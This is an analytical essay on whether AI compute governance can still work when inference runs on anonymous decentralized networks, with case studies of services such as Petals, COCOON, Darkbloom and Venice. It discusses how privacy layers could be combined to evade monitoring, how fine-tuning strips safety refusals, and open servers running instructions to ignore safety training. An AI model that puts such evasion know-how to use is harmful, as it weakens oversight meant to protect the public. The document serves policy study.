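# Can compute-based AI governance work when inference runs on anonymous decentralized networks?

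## What compute-based governance is, and the argument that anonymous networks defeat it

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. A government may restrict who can buy advanced chips, require firms that rent out chips to identify their customers, or impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to build. The United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it ordered American developers to report their largest projects, but the next administration revoked that order. Such measures are based on the assumption that powerful AI runs in large data centers owned by companies that a regulator can find. Networks of small, independently owned machines cast doubt on that assumption, and some of these networks also hide both the user and the request.

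*Compute* refers to both computation and the chips that supply it. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures a total, like miles, and FLOP per second measures a speed, like miles per hour.

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights, often many billions of them. During *training*, computers run huge quantities of text or images through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. *Inference* is the use of the trained model to answer requests. Training takes vastly more compute than answering one request, but popular models answer so many requests that most AI compute goes to inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference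 made up 90 percent of the division's workload.

Some developers keep their models' weights secret and answer requests from servers they control. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, copy, alter and run the model, which is then called *open-weight*. The developer cannot take it back.

A *compute provider* is a business that rents out chips or serves models on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term only for firms that provide access to hardware, not for services that sell a ready-made model. The difference matters because a firm that only rents out chips sees much less of what its customers do than one that serves models.

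### Why compute looked governable

Sastry and colleagues start by observing that more compute has reliably produced more capable models. The compute used to train notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, doubling about every six months. Data, algorithms and talent matter too, but people can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost. Talent is hard to measure, and in a free society the state mostly has no right to control it.

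Compute differs from these in four ways. It is *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a size Amazon had recently announced, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and it sits in an industrial building that usually shows up in satellite images. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at once. It is *quantifiable*, because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. And it comes from a *concentrated supply chain*. At the time, only ASML made the lithography machines that the most advanced chips depended on, TSMC manufactured most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) summarized the case for a general audience, saying that compute governance is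 important because it is feasible.

A large training run has all four properties. Several rules have used 10^26 FLOP as a trigger. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and Sastry and colleagues assume that training achieves about 30 percent of that. At this rate, the 20,000-chip cluster would need about 195 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Renting enough chips for a run the size of GPT-4's, roughly a fifth as large, would have cost about $100 million in early 2024. Runs of this size have to be planned, and they are hard to hide from a chip supplier and a power company.

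Even here, detection could become harder. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring, and recommends registration rules for clusters above a certain speed or memory size. The protocol in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) is meant to bypass the bottleneck more directly, by letting networks of smaller actors train capable models on consumer-grade machines. This would work only if developers can break training into pieces that such machines can handle.

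Answering a single request takes far less compute than the training run above. By the usual rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses roughly 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. About 700 billion such answers would use as much compute as that training run.

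Run the four properties against that request and little is left:

- **Detectability** fails. Sastry and colleagues concede that individual copies of a model need so little compute that finding the computers they run on is extremely difficult.
- **Excludability** survives in a weak form. The owner of a machine can still turn a stranger away, but a regulator would have to reach every owner, and nobody can exclude people from weights they have already downloaded.
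- **Quantifiability** holds and is nearly useless. Anyone running the machine can count the operations, but a dangerous answer costs no more than a harmless one of the same length.
- **Supply chain concentration** helps with chips that nobody has sold yet. It does nothing about the graphics cards already in people's homes, and Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to leave consumer hardware alone, partly for the sake of privacy.

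Inference on a commercial scale falls somewhere in the middle. Serving a model in high demand takes thousands of chips, and Sastry and colleagues expected those chips to sit in specialized data centers, where a regulator can find them. But they add in a footnote that wide deployment needs a lot of compute in total, which doesn't have to be centrally owned. Once the weights are public, many people can run the model themselves. Decentralized networks are an attempt to organize those people into a service.

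### Three instruments, and what someone has to know

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) rules come from banking, where the law requires banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying such rules to firms that rent out AI chips. The provider would record the customer's company name, registration and directors, trace the people who own or control the company, check all this against government registries, and ask broadly what the compute is for. KYC works only if someone can identify the customer. The proposal covers only customers buying enough compute to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models, and it explicitly excludes inference.

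A *compute threshold* is an amount of compute above which legal duties apply, such as reporting a project or testing a model for dangerous abilities. Enforcing a threshold requires someone to measure the compute used. Cloud firms can do this easily without looking at customers' data, because they bill by the chip-hour, and multiplying chip-hours by chip speed gives FLOP. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably also tell large-scale training from large-scale inference, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers based on such signs have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. The bigger limitation is that the thresholds count only training compute. A companion study, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026),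 compared the European, American and British regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference.

*Misuse monitoring* means checking what people ask a model and what it answers. The firm that serves the model runs requests and responses through automated filters, blocks what breaks its rules, and may suspend the account. This requires access to the content, which a firm that only rents out chips usually lacks. Heim and colleagues judged that such a provider cannot establish which model a customer is running, or on what data, without seeing the customer's code or data directly. Monitoring is therefore governance through the model's host and only indirectly through the chips. It still belongs with KYC and thresholds because it too depends on an identifiable company that operates the hardware and can refuse service.

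### The argument that anonymous networks defeat all three

Doubts about control through a few cloud companies are not new. Ansari cites Alexander, who holds that highly capable open-weight models have made it partly obsolete, since deployment no longer has to pass through those companies. Anonymous networks allow a more sweeping version of the objection, with five premises:

1. Models able to do serious harm are available as open weights, or will be.
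2. Independently owned machines can serve those models at usable speed and cost.
3. The network that joins the machines can hide both the user and the content of the request.
4. KYC, compute thresholds and misuse monitoring each need someone who knows the user, the amount of compute or the content.
5. No other point of control can do their work. (A point of control is a party or object through which a government can enforce a rule: a chip maker, a cloud firm, a payment service.)

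Therefore, compute-based governance cannot function.

Proponents of compute-based governance themselves provide some support for premise 1. Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model to enriching uranium, since both are slow, expensive steps that inspectors can watch. They add that the comparison has a limit: someone who knows how to design a bomb still has no enriched uranium, but someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product of the expensive step. Safety training offers limited protection after that. They cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single graphics processor to retrain Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat, after which it complied with the vast majority of harmful requests. The experiment shows how cheaply someone can remove a model's refusals, but premise 1 also requires that the model be capable of serious harm, which the experiment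 does not show for Llama 2.

Premises 2 and 3 have to be true of the same network at the same time. A fast network whose machine owners can read every prompt does not support the conclusion, and neither does a perfectly private one that takes an hour to answer. The network also has to offer something that a computer at home does not. Ansari observes that open-weight inference on a private machine has no shared monitoring, while a decentralized network at least has an identity that someone could monitor. Using a network to run a small model may therefore leave a user more exposed than running it at home. The network matters most for models too large for the user's own hardware, and those are the hardest for scattered machines to serve.

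Premise 4 does not fully follow from premise 3. Hiding the user and the content would prevent KYC and misuse monitoring, but thresholds depend on the amount of compute, which premise 3 does not cover. Two further claims could close this gap. The first is that each machine owner may see only a small part of the total, with nobody able to add up the parts. Ansari notes that many small deployments could together rival one large one without any of them becoming conspicuous. The second is that a regulator who wants the total for one customer must know which requests came from that customer, which anonymity prevents. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on how the network keeps its accounts, because paying machine owners for their work requires some measure of it.

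Ansari's survey of twenty ways to govern inference gives premise 4 considerable support. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at large providers, but almost all depend on a cooperative operator. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against an operator with the resources of a state, and only three partly effective. The main reason also applies to operators with fewer resources. The controls rely on a platform's logs, filters and quotas, and somebody who runs the model on their own infrastructure is outside that platform.

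The remaining premise, premise 5, is the strongest of the set. It covers every possible substitute, so a single one that works would refute it. Whether a substitute works depends on what compute governance is supposed to achieve.

### What it would mean for compute governance to function

Proponents of compute-based governance never promised that it would prevent all misuse. Sastry and colleagues write that regulating every deployment is neither feasible nor desirable, and they expected "ungovernable" compute to put more and more risky capabilities within reach as hardware and software improved. The argument from anonymous networks does show that some misuse would escape control, but one person with a dangerous model on a private computer is enough to show that, and proponents had already acknowledged it in print.

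A more modest aim is to *make misuse harder*, so that it takes more money, skill or time, or carries more risk of discovery. Sastry and colleagues lean toward this aim when they suggest that controls on compute may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it, and that society should use the delay to build defenses. The five premises are then less decisive than they seem, because each becomes a question of degree. A network that is slow, awkward to pay for or limited to weaker models still leaves a would-be attacker worse off than an open account with a leading AI company would. The effect of an anonymous network also depends on the attacker's next best option. Controls on networks add little difficulty if a laptop already does the job. But if the alternative is a hosted service that checks identities and reads prompts, an anonymous network of equal quality makes misuse a good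 deal easier.

The remaining aim is to *keep the largest developers accountable* by knowing who is training the most capable models and making those developers report, test and answer for what they build. This was the main aim of Heim and colleagues, who designed their scheme for a small number of corporate customers and meant to leave ordinary users out of it. A network that serves finished models does not hide who trained them. Compute governance could therefore still serve this aim even if all five premises were true, provided that frontier training stays in clusters a regulator can find, which is the condition Rahman worries about.

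The answer may well differ from one aim to the next, so showing that prevention is hopeless doesn't show whether accountability can work. But the release of model weights affects both aims. A developer can file every report, pass every test and then publish the weights, after which anyone can run the model on any machine that can hold it. Accountability measures can therefore reduce misuse on anonymous networks only if they take effect before the release.

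## Decentralized, anonymous and confidential: three properties that are often confused

The argument against compute-based governance depends on a network that is decentralized (it runs on many people's machines), anonymous (it hides the user) and confidential (it hides the request). Companies in this market tend to advertise all of this as "private" AI, but the properties are separate, and a regulator loses something different with each.

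A network is *decentralized* if its machines belong to many independent owners and none of them controls the whole. A service offers *anonymity* if no one can link a request to the person who made it. It offers *confidentiality* if no one but the user can read the request and the answer. When a network is decentralized, a government has no single company it can order to stop. Anonymity prevents the government from learning who the customer is, and confidentiality prevents it from learning what the customer asked or received.

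Most services hide a user's identity or prompts from some parties but not from everyone. A reseller can remove a customer's name before passing on a request, so the firm running the model doesn't know who is asking, but the reseller still does. A promise not to keep prompts doesn't make a service confidential, because a court can order a firm that can read prompts to start keeping them.

Each property can occur alone. A network of volunteers who can all read what passes through their machines is only decentralized. A company that runs a model in sealed hardware and bills a named customer offers only confidentiality. A company that accepted requests over Tor, a relay network that hides users' IP addresses, and took payment in vouchers bought with cash would offer only anonymity, since it could still read every prompt. That anonymity could easily be lost, because people put names, employers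 and addresses into their prompts.

### Seven cases

Running a model on one's own computer provides anonymity and confidentiality without a network. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Nobody else sees the prompt or learns that anyone wrote one.

Changing one setting on an Ollama server lets anyone on the internet reach its model. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security group SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 of these open servers in 130 countries over 293 days. If the owner has set no password, a stranger can use the model without an account, but the owner can read the prompts and see the network address they came from. The study calls these servers an anonymous network, referring to the anonymity of their owners rather than their users. The researchers could not classify the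 networks behind 16 to 19 percent of the servers, depending on the method.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) presents **Petals**, a volunteer system for models too large for one ordinary machine. Each volunteer holds a few consecutive layers of the model, and partial results travel from one machine to the next. Volunteers announce which layers they hold through a distributed hash table, an index that the participating computers keep jointly, so no company matches users to machines. The developers of Petals ask people not to send sensitive data over the public network, because the machines serving the layers can recover the inputs and outputs.

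COCOON, the Confidential Compute Open Network, is a token market that pays owners of GPU servers in Toncoin, the currency of the TON blockchain. The user's software sends each request to a proxy, which picks a machine. That machine runs the model in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developers want only the client to know the request and the answer. Paying in Toncoin requires no name, but it leaves a wallet address on a public ledger. Akash and Bittensor are older token markets. On Akash, machine owners bid to host a customer's software. On Bittensor, participants called validators score the work of others, and the scores determine how many tokens each earns.

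**Darkbloom**, from Eigen Labs, sends requests to privately owned Macs. Its homepage, *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs*, promises that the coordinator "routes traffic it cannot read" and that Mac owners cannot inspect a running request. Its documentation, as of late November 2026, contradicts both promises. "This is not end-to-end encryption between you and the provider," the company writes there. The coordinator decrypts each request in memory to route and bill it. The process on the Mac then handles the prompt as plain text, behind protections that make it harder, but not cryptographically impossible, for the owner to read.

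**Venice.** Venice resells access to models on other firms' machines, and Venice's *Privacy* lists four modes:

- In Anonymous mode, Venice withholds the customer's identity from the firm that runs the model, but that firm can read the prompt.
- In Private mode, a contract forbids keeping the prompt after the request is complete.
- In TEE mode, the model runs in protected hardware, but according to Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* the request still reaches Venice as plain text.
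- In E2EE (end-to-end encrypted) mode, the user's own device encrypts the prompt, and Venice relays text it cannot read.

In all four, Venice may process account or wallet identifiers and IP addresses.

Cohere, a large AI developer, sells a confidential service called Encrypted Vaults, which runs its own models and some open ones in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Before sending anything, the customer can check an *attestation*, a hardware-signed certificate that identifies the code running inside. Larger companies are moving the same way. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference.

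| Case | Who holds the weights | Who can read the prompt | Who can learn the user's identity | Who gets paid | Whom a government could order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own computer | The user | The user | Nobody else | Nobody | The user |
| Open Ollama server | The server's owner | The server's owner | The owner sees a network address | Nobody | The owner or the hosting company, if anyone can find them |
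| Petals | Volunteers, a few layers each | Volunteers serving the layers | Volunteers see a network address | Nobody | Each volunteer separately |
| COCOON | GPU owners | By design, only the software in the TEE | The proxy's operator sees a network address; the ledger shows a wallet | GPU owners, in Toncoin | Proxy operators and GPU owners |
| Darkbloom | Mac owners | The coordinator and the software on the Mac; the Mac's owner, with effort | Eigen Labs | Mac owners | Eigen Labs |
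| Venice | The firms that run the models | E2EE: by design, only the software in the TEE. Other modes: Venice in transit, and in some also the firm running the model | Venice | Venice and those firms | Venice |
| Cohere's Encrypted Vaults | Cohere | By design, only the software in the TEE | Cohere | Cohere | Cohere |

Juraj Bednar, a developer who wrote an encryption tool for Venice users, audited Venice's end-to-end encrypted mode in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026). He found that the attestation leaves out the model weights and the software that serves them, so it covers less than the phrase "private inference" suggests.

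### Decentralized machines, one coordinator

In four of the seven cases, the machines belong to many owners. The open Ollama servers and Petals have no coordinator, and nobody is paid in either. COCOON and Darkbloom pay machine owners, and both put an intermediary between the user and the machine. They need one because something has to find an available machine, count the tokens, charge the customer and pass on the earnings. A blockchain can handle the payments, as COCOON's does, but a proxy still has to choose the machine.

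Darkbloom shows how much can depend on that one party. Under Darkbloom's *Terms of Service* (2026), users and Mac owners both contract with Eigen Labs, which may suspend either without notice and may demand proof of identity before it enables billing or payouts. Darkbloom's *Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to collect email addresses, wallet addresses, IP addresses and Mac owners' tax details, and to disclose them to law enforcement where the law requires. About every five minutes, the coordinator verifies that each Mac's security settings are still in place. Those checks rely on Apple's services, and Eigen Labs warns that Apple could restrict or end them at any time. An order to Eigen Labs, an American company, would shut the network down even if the Macs were in homes all over the world.

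Premise 4 left open whether anyone in a decentralized network could add up a single customer's usage. Darkbloom's coordinator can, because it records the account and the number of tokens for every request. It also handles the text of each request, though the company says it doesn't log that text. A regulator could have KYC, compute thresholds and misuse monitoring at Darkbloom, much as at an ordinary cloud firm.

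### Private content, known customer

Venice's E2EE mode and Cohere's vaults hide content, but neither is built to hide the customer from the company that sells the service. A government could still require both companies to identify customers and report their usage, but it could not expect them to screen prompts they cannot read. In Venice's Anonymous mode, by contrast, the firm running the model can screen every prompt without knowing who sent it, so it needs Venice's help to trace or block the sender of a dangerous request.

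A regulator can learn very little from the word "private" on a company's website. It may mean that the company has promised not to keep prompts, that it hides customers' identities from a supplier, or that it has made itself unable to read the prompts. Only the last prevents the company from complying with an order to read prompts, and only if the hardware and the software around it work as intended.

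### What it would take to have all three

Decentralization requires many hardware owners who can serve the model, alone or in groups, and a system for finding, checking and rewarding them that no single party runs. Anonymity requires hiding the user's network address from everyone along the route, including the coordinator. Access and payment must not reveal the user's name either, because logging in or paying with a card would make hiding the address useless. Confidentiality requires that the text stay encrypted from the user's device until it is inside hardware whose owner cannot see what it is processing.

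These requirements are in tension. Machine owners have an incentive to run a smaller model than they advertise, and catching them requires someone who can monitor the whole network. Paying them requires counting their work. A TEE is only as trustworthy as the chip maker whose keys back its attestation, so even a network with no coordinator would depend on a company such as Intel or Nvidia to vouch for its machines.

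*PlanetServe* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest toward meeting all three properties. It sends each request through other users' computers, so that the machine running the model cannot easily tell who asked, and it proposes trusted execution environments (TEEs) for sensitive prompts. Contributors earn credit instead of money. For example, an organization that lends 5 servers for 30 days may run its own model on 30 similar servers for 5 days.

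PlanetServe has a committee instead of a single coordinator. Its members, which might include well-known university research teams, keep the lists of users and machines and score the machines' answers. Every user registers an IP address and a public key with the committee, so it knows who belongs to the network, though the design should keep it from knowing who sent which request. A list is valid only if more than two thirds of the members sign it, so a government that could shut down a third of them could stop newcomers from getting a valid list. Fang and colleagues tested a prototype in a public cloud, with artificial delays to imitate the internet.

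As of December 2026, no running service appears to have all three properties, but users can come closer by combining services. Venice lets customers pay for each request from a wallet of USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, without opening an account. A customer who also used E2EE mode and connected through Tor would reveal to Venice little more than a wallet address. Their requests would be confidential and, depending on how they funded the wallet, fairly anonymous, but a government could still order Venice to close. Doing the same with COCOON might add decentralization if enough independent people ran its proxies.

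### Local inference, where there is no network to govern

When a model runs on the user's own computer, the user, the machine's owner and the coordinator are the same person. Prompts stay on the machine, there is no account, and the user makes no payments after buying the machine. Local inference gives a user more anonymity and confidentiality than any network above, without needing cryptography, and Bednar ranks it above every hosted service for this reason. A government can still act on the sale of the hardware and the release of the weights, but both happen before the use that concerns it. Once someone has the hardware and the weights, the government can act on that use only through ordinary police work, such as searching the house.

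How much rules for networks can achieve therefore depends on what people can afford to run at home. Bednar estimates that two of Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computers, at about $10,000 for the pair, can run a model with more than 200 billion parameters. Over two years, the hardware and electricity would cost $460 to $480 a month. He calculates that an owner would have to generate more than half a billion tokens a month for this to cost less than a cheap hosted model. Buying the hardware makes no economic sense for most people, but someone planning serious harm may accept the extra cost to avoid being observed.

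The same software can also combine local and networked use. Darkbloom offers Mac owners software that runs models on their own machines and sends only the overflow to the network. A regulator with full access to the coordinator's records would see only that overflow.

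## Which models scattered machines can run, and how well

The argument against compute-based governance holds only if dangerous models are or will be available as open weights (premise 1) and independently owned machines can serve them at usable speed and cost (premise 2). Neither premise covers closed models such as Claude and GPT, because node operators cannot run them unless somebody leaks or steals the weights. A network can forward a request to a closed model, but the developer's servers process it, so the developer can screen it.

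### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

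In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of model capability, put the average lag since January at four months. The gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is longer on some specialized tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they can see. All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

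A lag of a few months supports premise 1 only if models that old can do serious harm. For cyberattacks, there is good evidence that they can. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on a simulated corporate network, using a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although the network had no active defenders. Across all its cyber tests, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most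 of 2025. The models' built-in refusals hardly hindered the testing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model in cyber at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. For example, the results don't show whether an open model could help someone build a biological weapon. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for some cyberattacks but unsettled elsewhere.

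Capabilities take longer to reach hardware that people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. The real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that performance like GLM-5.2's would fit on one such card in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the frontier in cyber, so if Osman is right, frontier cyber capabilities would take about two years to reach a gaming card.

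### Whole copies and split layers

Machines with different owners can serve a model in two ways. Each machine can hold a whole copy and answer requests alone, as the open Ollama servers do, or it can hold only some of the model's layers, as in Petals, so that several machines have to work together on every answer.

Which of the two is possible depends on memory. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Developers often compress weights to 4 bits, which lowers quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB, and one with a trillion takes up 500 GB. A good gaming card has 24 GB, so the trillion-parameter model would need 21 of them.

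That leaves almost no room for the *attention cache*, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that 2,048 tokens of text take up 9.6 GB of cache in a model the size of GPT-3. Newer designs use less cache per token, but people also give models much longer texts.

The best open models are larger still. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are used for any one token. Most layers have 896 small subnetworks each, called *experts*, and use 16 of them per token. This *mixture-of-experts* design reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts and so all of them must stay loaded. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 TB. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi site as K3 with more training after the initial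 phase, so it should need about as much memory.

A single large server can hold all of that. Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting graphics processors, recommends one with eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips in its guide *Kimi K3*. Much smaller models can run on a desktop computer. Classmethod (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop. The model generated 108 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. At 4 bits, its weights would also fit on a 24 GB gaming card.

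Running a whole model on each machine therefore works well, but it is of limited use to anyone hoping to escape control. A network of home computers mainly saves the user from buying a similar computer. A network of eight-chip servers can offer the best open models, but those servers are expensive and usually sit in data centers, where a regulator can look for them. Only splitting a model's layers across machines might let hard-to-find machines run the largest models.

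### The path of one token

In Petals, the program on the user's computer is called the client. It produces each token in five steps:

1. The client turns the latest token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. For this it needs only a small part of the model, less than 3 percent of the weights in the case of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.
2. It sends the vector to a machine that holds the first layers. That machine runs them, using its attention cache for the earlier tokens.
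3. The machine passes on a new vector of the same size to the holder of the next layers, and so on down the chain.
4. The last machine returns its vector to the client, which converts it into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.
5. The client starts again with the token it has just picked.

The machines cannot start on the next token early, because it depends on the one before.

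Home computers also drop out without warning, and when one does, its part of the attention cache is lost. The client therefore keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage of the chain. If a machine drops out, the client finds another with the same layers and resends the copy, so the answer can continue. This requires several machines for every part of the model, which is far more machines than are needed just to fit the model in memory.

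The time to generate one token includes the network delay on each hop, the time to transmit the vector, and the time to compute the layers. A chain of seven machines has eight hops, counting the one into the first machine and the one out of the last. At 50 milliseconds per hop, the delay adds up to 400 milliseconds per token, which limits one user to 2.5 tokens a second. Transmitting a 16 KB vector, typical of a 70-billion-parameter model, adds just over a millisecond per hop on a 100 Mbit/s connection.

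*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing time at 1 to 3 milliseconds per layer on a desktop graphics card. For a model with 80 layers, that brings the speed down to about two tokens a second or slightly less, so a 1,000-token answer would take 8 to 11 minutes.

Published speeds are in the same range. In their reviews of earlier systems, *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) both report that Petals runs BLOOM at about one token a second. That is still much faster than running such a model on a single graphics card by loading a few layers at a time from ordinary memory. Borzunov and colleagues calculate that this method would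 take at least 11 seconds per token for a model of about the same size.

For long prompts, bandwidth matters more than delay, because the machines can process all the tokens together but have to send a vector for each one. A prompt of 5,000 tokens at 16 KB each comes to about 80 MB, which takes roughly 6.5 seconds per hop at 100 Mbit/s. The seven machines would need about 46 seconds to receive it one after another. Sending it in ten pieces, so that all the machines can work at once, would cut this to about 10 seconds.

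Many homes have slower connections. Chen and colleagues give a range of 20 to 500 Mbit/s, and at 20 Mbit/s each hop would take over half a minute. Transfers can be slow even between data centers. *PDD* (2026), a proposal for dividing inference between distant data centers, reports that moving the attention cache between them took 1 to 20 seconds and made up most of the total delay on some requests.

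Kimi K3 would be much harder to split. It has 93 layers of about 15 GB each, so a 24 GB card can hold only one layer. Machines could also divide the work inside a layer, but they would have to exchange results several times per layer, which Chen and colleagues consider practical only over very fast local connections. The table shows the resulting speeds, which for split models are upper limits because they count only a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop.

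| Arrangement | Machines | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 35-billion-parameter model, whole, on a desktop computer (measured by Classmethod) | 1 | 108 |
| 300-billion-parameter model, split over 24 GB cards | 7 | 2.5 |
| Trillion-parameter model, split over 24 GB cards | at least 21 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3, split over desktop computers with 128 GB | 14 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3, split over 24 GB cards | 93 | 0.2 |

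At 0.2 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes well over an hour. A patient user with one question might accept that, but modern models often do their best work by writing long chains of reasoning or acting as agents over many steps. Ansari counts this extra work at inference as a separate source of capability, so a slow network also makes a model less capable in practice. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated network. If the model had to write only a tenth of those, a decentralized network producing 2.5 tokens a second would need 46 days.

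### What batching and speculative decoding change

While a vector is in transit, the machine that sent it can work on other people's requests. This *batching* greatly increases a network's total output, but each user still waits just as long for each token.

Batching also uses up the bandwidth between machines. Chen and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model on three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, processing 32 requests at a time. Communication took 56.6 percent of the time, compared with 17.8 percent when the cards shared a data-center network. Their system, BloomBee, compresses the vectors, puts more layers on fewer machines, and sends one group of requests while computing the next. It processed up to 1.76 times as many tokens as Petals and a similar system called Helix. They present it as a tool for jobs where nobody is waiting, such as processing a large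 set of documents. Another recent system, Parallax, cut the delay of the slowest responses by a factor of up to 2.6 compared with other decentralized systems.

*Speculative decoding* helps the individual user more. A small model on the user's own computer predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass through the chain. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, the seven-machine chain would generate 7.5 tokens a second, about as fast as people read, instead of 2.5. Sending five predicted tokens at 16 KB each takes only 6.4 milliseconds per hop at 100 Mbit/s.

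But speculative decoding works less well on a busy network. The more efficient versions test many continuations at once and must send separate vectors for each. Chen and colleagues found that when a batch of users does this, the added traffic can make speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding. BloomBee therefore discards unpromising continuations before sending them.

None of this makes the largest models practical on home hardware. Tripling the speed of Kimi K3 on 93 gaming cards would give only about 0.6 tokens a second. Premise 2 holds for models that fit on one machine, whether a small model on a desktop or a huge one on a data-center server. It also holds for mid-sized models split between homes, if the user is patient. It is false for now for the best open models on home hardware, and will stay false unless those models shrink or home computers gain much more memory.

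### What people leave open to the internet

The scan of open Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys gives some idea of what scattered owners run. The researchers recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 hosts. Most hosts were short-lived, and more than a third appeared only once, but about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for 76 percent of the sightings. About 5,000 of the more capable hosts were reachable 87 percent of the time on average.

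The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 percent of hosts, and the next most common sizes were smaller. A 14-billion-parameter model has a two-hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters. Of the compression formats the researchers saw, 72 percent used 4 bits. Nearly half of the hosts offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or use other software. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training.

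For the hosts they could classify, the researchers knew only the type of network, such as a cloud company's or a home internet provider's, and not the name of the person responsible. An investigator could ask the internet provider for that name, but doing so for thousands of hosts in 130 countries would be slow.

This kind of scan cannot measure how much people use these servers, because it records only that the scanner reached a host. The data also don't show who the users are or what they want. SentinelLABS says an attacker could use these machines to produce spam, phishing and disinformation at no cost, but it did not measure how often this happens. The host count may also be too high, because a home computer whose network address changes would be counted several times if the researchers identified hosts by address.

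### How much inference this is, and what it costs

Nobody appears to publish a total for inference on decentralized networks. The nearest figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model hosts and handles about 25 trillion tokens a day. According to Miller, hosts that run models in TEEs receive at most 0.5 percent of that, or 125 billion tokens. One of them, Phala, was getting 40 to 75 billion a day until November 11, 2026, when OpenRouter disconnected it after a security breach and Phala lost most of its traffic.

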